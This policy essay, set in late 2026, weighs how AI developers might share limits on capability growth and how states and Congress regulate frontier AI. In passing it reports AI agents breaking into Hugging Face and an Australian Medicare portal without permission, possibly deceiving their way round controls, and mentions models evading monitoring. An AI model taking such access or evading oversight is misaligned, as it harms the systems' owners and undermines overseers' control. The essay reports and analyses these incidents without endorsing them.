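Lobstermen can see each other's buoys, but AI companies train their models inside private data centres and may use them there for months before release. A rival can test a finished product but can't see what its maker is training now, or how much of that work AI does. Shared limits therefore need a number that outsiders can check, and in November and December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued over which one to use.

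Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure of how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to guess the next token, a word or a piece of one. Its loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of tokens in a test passage and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Better models score lower.

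Pachocki argues that new abilities mostly come from better prediction, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Under this proposal, developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

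Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

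Kaplan welcomed the data but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

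OpenAI's own figures support him. Mowshowitz reads them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. For most of that period, perplexity would have changed very little, so a limit on it would have largely missed models learning to reason through long problems.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker. He worries, too, that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models acting against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes a related worry that companies could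 use a pause to find better ways to train.

Even honest companies would struggle to compare scores, because their models divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln p of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so on a simple comparison they would look much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the companies would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of their training data.

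Kaplan is right that loss is a poor limit by itself, but Pachocki had not proposed using it alone. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those measures are closer to the actual dangers but harder to make precise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

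Another approach is to monitor how companies use their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job it runs and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a company going at full speed uses 66 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable, while one holding back uses 20 per cent.

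A gap that large should be easy to see, but companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their work. Dean and Larsen think basic logs would not be enough to catch this, though extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies can't easily get round. The simplest definition would count all of a company's work, but the company could then not use its spare computers for safety research during a slowdown. They therefore allow exceptions, but would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.

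None of these methods was in general use by early December 2026.

### A company that expects to win

The self-enforcement inequality gives a rough idea of when a developer would keep a shared limit:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Here R is a company's payoff per round from complying, T is its payoff per round from cheating unnoticed, and P is its payoff per round after cooperation collapses. The lag before cheating is detected is k, and d is the weight the company puts on the next round.

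Suppose a round lasts six months, roughly one generation of models. With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2 as before, the right-hand side is 0.5. Suppose also that a company values the next round at 95 per cent of this one, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance in each round that somebody will win the race permanently, so its d is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. It will keep the limit if the others would notice a breach within two rounds, because 0.76² is 0.58, which is above 0.5. It won't if they would take three, because 0.76³ is only 0.44. Anthropic took eleven months, nearly two rounds, to notice a gap in its own weapons classifiers.

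The result changes if the company expects to win. Suppose it expects P to be 8, more than the 6 it earns by complying. The right-hand side becomes 4/2, or 2. Since d cannot exceed 1, the inequality fails however patient the company is and however quickly violations are detected. A company that is well behind may still find the limit worth keeping, but the leader's compliance matters most.

OpenAI's pauses suggest that real companies sometimes do better than this. Its executives may care about safety for its own sake, and an AI agent that escapes can damage the company that built it. But both pauses followed an accident. A harder test would be keeping a limit before anything has gone wrong, while a rival catches up.

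### Why more rivals, and more knowledge of them, can raise the risk

The inequality assumes that companies meet again after a breach. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a one-round race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of care s between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

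The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it is unsafe, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than disaster.

How much care teams take depends on what they know:

- If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each team chooses s = μ/(ne). A little more care makes winning more valuable, but a team wins only one time in n, so with more teams there is less reason to bother.
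- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)). Skilled teams can afford more care.
- If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader chooses s = D/e, where D is its lead over the second team. If it took more care than that, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

In each case s stops at 1, which is perfect safety. The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its highest (e = 1) and skill ranges from 0 to 2:

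| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

When two teams can't see each other's progress, neither cuts corners on safety, because each has an even chance of winning and would rather win safely. If they can see each other's progress, a team with a small lead has to take risks to keep it. With five teams, the risk is higher in every case.

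Neither effect always holds. If teams dislike each other less and know only their own skill, an extra team can lower the risk slightly, because the best team in a larger group is likely to be more skilled and can take more care. When teams' skills differ little compared with how much care slows them down, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's skill than to know only their own.

The model makes the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic look more awkward. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", and Kaplan answered with Anthropic's scores. In a pure race, sharing scores could encourage whoever is slightly behind to take risks. But companies can't keep a common limit if nobody knows who has reached it. An independent checker could address both problems by seeing the exact scores and publishing only whether each company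 was below the limit, so that rivals wouldn't learn how far ahead anyone was.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams can't punish one another, revise their choices or make agreements, and they face no customers, courts or regulators. Taking care never helps a team win, although in practice a safer product may sell better. These omissions probably make the model too pessimistic. Other assumptions make it more optimistic, because its teams know the true chance of disaster and suffer from it as much as everyone else, whereas a real company might underestimate the danger or expect strangers to bear most of the harm.

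The assumption that one company will win also looks doubtful so far. Several companies have stayed near the frontier, and open-weight developers are only months behind. That could change if AI starts to do most AI research and the company with the best model pulls away. Companies that expect this may cooperate less, even if it never happens.

### Who pays for an accident?

The teams in that model cut corners even when a disaster would ruin them too, so sharing the harm does not guarantee caution, but it should still help. Several forces now make AI companies bear some of the harm from accidents they cause.

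Lawsuits are the most direct. California has sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, and a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most 1 per cent of its value, or $5 billion. It would therefore turn down a $20 billion safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would cost far less than the expected harm.

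Insurance can help with this if insurers inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. American reactor owners also insure one another. By law, if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers, every owner must contribute, with a limit of more than $150 million for each of its reactors. A utility therefore has a financial reason to care how its competitors run their plants. The White House accord creates no such pool, and insurers would find one hard to price because they have few AI accidents to learn from.

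Selling shares to the public has already made Anthropic describe its progress more precisely. But securities law protects people who bought shares because of a misleading statement, not people harmed by a model. Shareholders also want growth, and many would see a long pause as a loss.

A shared reputation may now be the strongest of these forces. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the bills before Congress would cover other frontier developers too. Anthropic therefore has reason to care how OpenAI tests its models, much as careful aircraft makers had reason to care about barnstormers. Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents but not pollution, which suggests that a shared reputation will work best for harm that is sudden and easy to trace. An AI agent that breaks into a named company's computers causes harm of that kind. But if a terrorist got small pieces of advice from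 five different models, some of them open-weight, investigators might never learn which developer had been careless.

The last column of this table shows how firmly the evidence from 2026 supports each judgement about AI.

| Condition | Historical case | AI in December 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members who know each other | Maine's harbour gangs | Partly met. There are a handful of leaders, but open-weight rivals are about three months behind. | High |
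| Repeated dealing, with no last round in sight | New Bedford's whalers | Partly met. Companies return favours, but one that expects to win for good has little reason to. | Medium |
| Quick detection of breaches | Peruvian farmers waiting for water | Mostly unmet. Training is hidden, and the companies disagree about what to measure. | High |
| Penalties that start small and grow | The impounded cow in Nepal | Unmet. Criticism is easy, but antitrust law stands in the way of anything stronger. | High |
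| Stable stakes | Whaling before its decline | Unmet. The expected prize is enormous and may go to one company. | Medium |
| Harm that falls on members | Reactor owners who insure one another | Partly met for accidents that people can trace, and hardly at all for very large or untraceable harm. | Medium |

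## Is the state already taking over AI safety rules?

A government can penalize AI companies for breaking their promises and appoint inspectors the companies did not choose, which the promises alone do not provide. By early December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had enacted laws on advanced AI models. Congress had several bills but had passed none. The Trump administration had already held back two companies' new models without any licensing law.

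### From company document to legal duty

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Center Forward (2026) records. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers. A company counts as one if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. (A company that reached the same abilities with less computing power would escape the definition, though the state reviews it every year.)

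Such a company has to write a frontier safety framework, publish it and follow it. The company, not the state, sets the capability thresholds and chooses the safeguards. But once the framework is published, departing from it breaks the law, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance.

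California's attorney general can hold an AI company to its current safety framework, much as the state told judges in 1851 to follow gold miners' own customs. But a miner could not change his district's code by himself, whereas an AI company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three. The table also includes the European Union's AI Act.

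| Law | When duties begin | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Compulsory outside audit | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, AI Safety Act | Enacted mid-2026, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yes, every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
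| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Depends on severity | Not in the Act itself | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a company must tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The European law also works through a code. The AI Act puts binding duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to meet them (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Companies that sign and follow the code have a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still binds it.

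For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million (0.005 per cent of revenue), while the European maximum is $600 million (3 per cent). A lawsuit in California would hurt such a company mainly through bad publicity and the internal documents it might have to hand over.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research group CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and codes. It finds that the modest ones, which mirrored what the industry already did, became law, while the strictest did not. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Drafts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act included outside review, but legislators removed it from both, in New York after fierce opposition.

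Illinois kept the audits, but it lets each developer hire its own auditor. The factories in Gujarat did that before the experiment there.

### Why a company might keep two policies

Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This separation is understandable, because a company's lawyers will want the enforceable text to contain only what the company is sure it can do, while its safety staff may want to announce goals they could miss. If there were only one document, the lawyers would probably have the ambitious goals removed.

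The drawback is that outsiders have to work out which promises the state can enforce. Anthropic's voluntary policy, for example, includes a plan to log all its critical AI development work, but a reader can't assume that California could act if the company stopped. The ban on misleading statements also gives the state some power over voluntary documents, but a company that sincerely makes a promise and later drops it has not necessarily misled anyone.

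The two documents can also cover different dangers. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not include AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its own threshold for such research therefore mattered under its voluntary policy and to its investors, but did not obviously trigger anything under SB 53.

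### Trust first, verification later

The most detailed defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by thirteen writers led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It argues that if legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose enough for public bodies to check their claims.

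So far the law has done more to build trust than to verify what companies do, since California doesn't routinely inspect them. The state does receive incident reports and, every three months, a summary of the risks from models that companies use internally. It also protects employees who report dangers. These are improvements, especially the summaries, because the worst incidents of 2026 began inside laboratories.

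The definition of a reportable incident may also be too narrow. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report the break-in would probably depend on whether the agents had used deception to get round the company's controls. Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as unfinished. They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

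The careers of the report's contributors show how few people know this field. One writer now works at Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser to the report now works at OpenAI. The state needs people with this expertise, but the companies can usually pay them more.

### Lawsuits, subpoenas and a Medicare portal

Prosecutors have started suing over AI safety without waiting for AI laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California sued in November over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

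The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told its customers with what it did. None of these cases has yet established that a company broke the law.

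Australia has gone further towards new duties, after an incident of its own. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare statistics without permission. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that developers of the most advanced models would face six legal duties, as Mills reports in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (2026). They would have to:

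- keep their models secure during development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- submit models to independent evaluation
- tell the government quickly about significant incidents
- publish safety frameworks
- update their practices as standards change

A new regulator would enforce these duties. The government expects to pass the law in early 2027, but on the day of the announcement it had no bill text and had not settled the penalties.

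Five months passed between the Medicare incident and the announcement, whereas the farmers on the Yuba waited 22 years for their injunction. A government may move faster when it is the victim, and this one knew whose agent had broken in. American legislators also reacted quickly to the Hugging Face incident, although introducing a bill is easier than passing one. Within weeks, members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

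### What Congress is considering

For most of 2026, the leading federal proposals would have weakened state laws while adding federal ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also have overridden state laws. The Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models.

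Opponents blocked another bill, by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, on 29 September, the day the six companies signed the White House accord. The timing doesn't show that the accord replaced the bill. But a signed promise gives a reluctant legislator a reason to wait, and the nuclear utilities founded INPO partly in the hope of avoiding stricter rules.

By December three stronger bills were on the table. Hashim and colleagues compare them in their newsletter, and point out that none of the three would override stricter state laws. This is how they differ:

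| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Status | Discussion draft, 2 December | Introduced 3 December | Revised version of a July bill |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
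| What a model needs before release | To meet safety standards set by the government | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |

An independent verification organisation is a private auditor with a government licence. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the June draft that preceded FRONTIER would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, certify these auditors. Certification would keep out the worst auditors but would not by itself stop a developer from choosing a lenient one from the rest, which is an argument for SAFE's use of government staff.

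The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of AI progress. It would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, keep to those limits, and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Rivals that agree on limits among themselves run an antitrust risk, which this power would remove because each company would be obeying the government. CAISI would still have to decide what to measure, which Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about.

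*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, proposes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. When she and her co-sponsors published the outline in November, Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Brokers and nuclear operators do police themselves, though they are overseen by a regulator.

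The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's other duties would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028 to comply. At the recent pace, they would release about three generations of models in that time, and open-weight developers would have had time to publish models that match most of what the leading companies' models can do today.

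Congress would have to move quickly to pass a bill by March, because unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January and the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, but the president can veto what they pass, and only one Republican has so far sponsored SAFE.

### The bill that Anthropic wrote

Some of the companies that would have to obey a federal law are helping to draft it. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping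 its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

SB 53 uses the same numbers, but to define which risks a company must plan for. A company can plan for a danger years ahead, while a government that has to prove the danger is imminent may not be able to act until the model is already in use. Neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the one in Australia seems to have come close to 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage, so neither would by itself have justified stopping a model.

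Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. That condition is a weak protection because the evaluators would still want the next contract.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it even harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic replied that the bill contained "sensible policies" it had openly advocated since June. After the criticism, it said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

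Anthropic's bill would still have created duties that federal law now lacks. But the aviation companies that asked for regulation got protection from competitors as well as safety rules. Legislators therefore have reason to welcome a company's knowledge but set the thresholds themselves.

### Does the government already decide what comes out?

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. OpenAI gave it GPT-5.5 before launch, though no law required this. The institute found a general way around the model's safeguards and published the result.

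The American arrangement became less voluntary after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Anthropic thought the model was too good at hacking for general release, so it gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for testing such models. The order said it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

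Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for Mythos and for Fable, the version it sold to the public. Researchers had found ways round the models' safeguards, according to Mills (2026). *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* calls the licence requirement the first American use of export controls on model weights. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreign users. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not check the nationality of every customer.

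On 26 June OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The group, a liberal critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It mainly objects that one official can now decide, in secret and without a statute, which company may sell its product. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February, so outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or a grudge motivated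 the decision.

The criticism seems right about those two releases. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It is harder to say how far the system extends, because the administration finished its framework in August and did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, found in October that the public still did not know which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent.)

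Herbert Hoover's licensing of radio stations also relied largely on broadcasters' consent, until Zenith withdrew its own. The administration is in a stronger position than Hoover was, because a statute authorizes export controls. But Congress has never given any agency the power to license AI models, and a developer whose board is impatient to release a finished model might test the administration's authority.

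The MONITOR Act would give the practice a legal basis, but it would also face a legal test of its own. If courts treat what a model writes as protected speech, a licensing system will need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. The present arrangement is not known to have any of these. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that holding back American models will slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. A twelve-day delay does little harm of that kind, but a delay of several months might do more.

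### Should private experts write the standards?

The administration's handling of Mythos is the best argument against letting a president control AI standards. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, made that case in September, after Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. Gadinis infers that any new AI regulator would also answer to the White House (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026).

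Gadinis would rather have a board like the one that writes international accounting standards. It would decide what an AI laboratory must do, and independent auditors would check that the laboratory had done it. The accounting board began in 1973 as a committee set up in London by accounting bodies. Its members worked part-time and kept their ties to firms until America's Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the members became full-time, gave up those ties, and began to draw salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

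He supports this by claiming that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own system almost intact. That description fits the code of practice better than the Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published the first safety framework.

Gadinis's design deals well with political control and can draw on people who know the work. But it may be slow, since the accountants took 28 years to turn their club into an independent board. They did so only when a regulator withheld its approval, and governments later made the standards compulsory. AI companies would need the same pressure from the state, which Gadinis wants to keep at a distance.

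Accountants mostly decide how to describe what a company has done, whereas an AI board would have to decide how much danger other people should accept. The geneticists at Asilomar drew criticism for settling that question among themselves.

### Or a self-regulatory body with public safeguards?

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis published a plan for a FINRA-style standards body. Companies would submit their models for tests of dangerous abilities up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three former officials and policy researchers and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the plan a reasonable answer to a real problem but identifies questions it leaves open.

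The first is who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. The article therefore recommends separating three jobs that the brokers' body combines. Money from outside the industry would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay only for shared testing equipment and software. The evaluators would be separate from both.

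This addresses the risk of capture more carefully than the three companies have so far done for their planned Standards Authority. It would not remove the problem, because people are influenced by their own interests as well as by their budgets. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, yet critics still worry that the public governors' own conflicts of interest will pull the board away from the public's priorities.

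Unlike FINRA, an AI body would also be one of the world's best targets for spies, because it would hold unreleased models from every leading developer and reports on what each model could do. If intelligence agencies took over its security, they might end up running the body. If it had to protect itself, a thief might need to break into only one place to steal all the models.

Membership of the brokers' association took 45 years to become compulsory. If Hassabis's voluntary stage lasted even a tenth as long, it would outlast several generations of models. A law could avoid this delay by setting a date at the outset for testing to become compulsory.

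### Public regulation faces the same three objections

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the federal communications regulator, states his view in the title of his Brookings Institution article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, would accept a self-regulatory body only as part of a public system, and worries about locking in rules that favour a few established companies and their investors. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media as a recent precedent. Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves, and he considers the result a failure.

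The case for public regulation is that a legislature answers, however imperfectly, to people who might be harmed by a model, whereas a standards board answers to nobody in particular. But public regulation is slow too. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposal into the AI Act, and has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the meantime, companies began to sell AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not suit agents because its drafters assumed that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release.

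Defenders of lighter laws draw the opposite lesson from that delay. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A duty to publish a framework does not become obsolete when the models improve, but it protects people only if somebody reads the framework and can act on it.

Capture is a problem for public bodies as well. Legislators dropped outside audits from two state laws, Anthropic drafted a federal bill, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the industry's part in writing Europe's standards could weaken them. Private bodies are no less prone to capture, but a company that lobbies a legislature has to face opponents. Anthropic's draft leaked, critics attacked it in public, and the company agreed to change it. A weak standard written inside an industry association might never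 have faced such criticism.

Lack of expertise is the hardest objection to answer because it applies to every proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that its most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Without those methods, neither a president nor a private board can apply the tests. Governments can at least pay for the research and require companies to supply the data. The SAFE AI Act also proposes placing government evaluators inside the laboratories, where they would learn the work by doing it.
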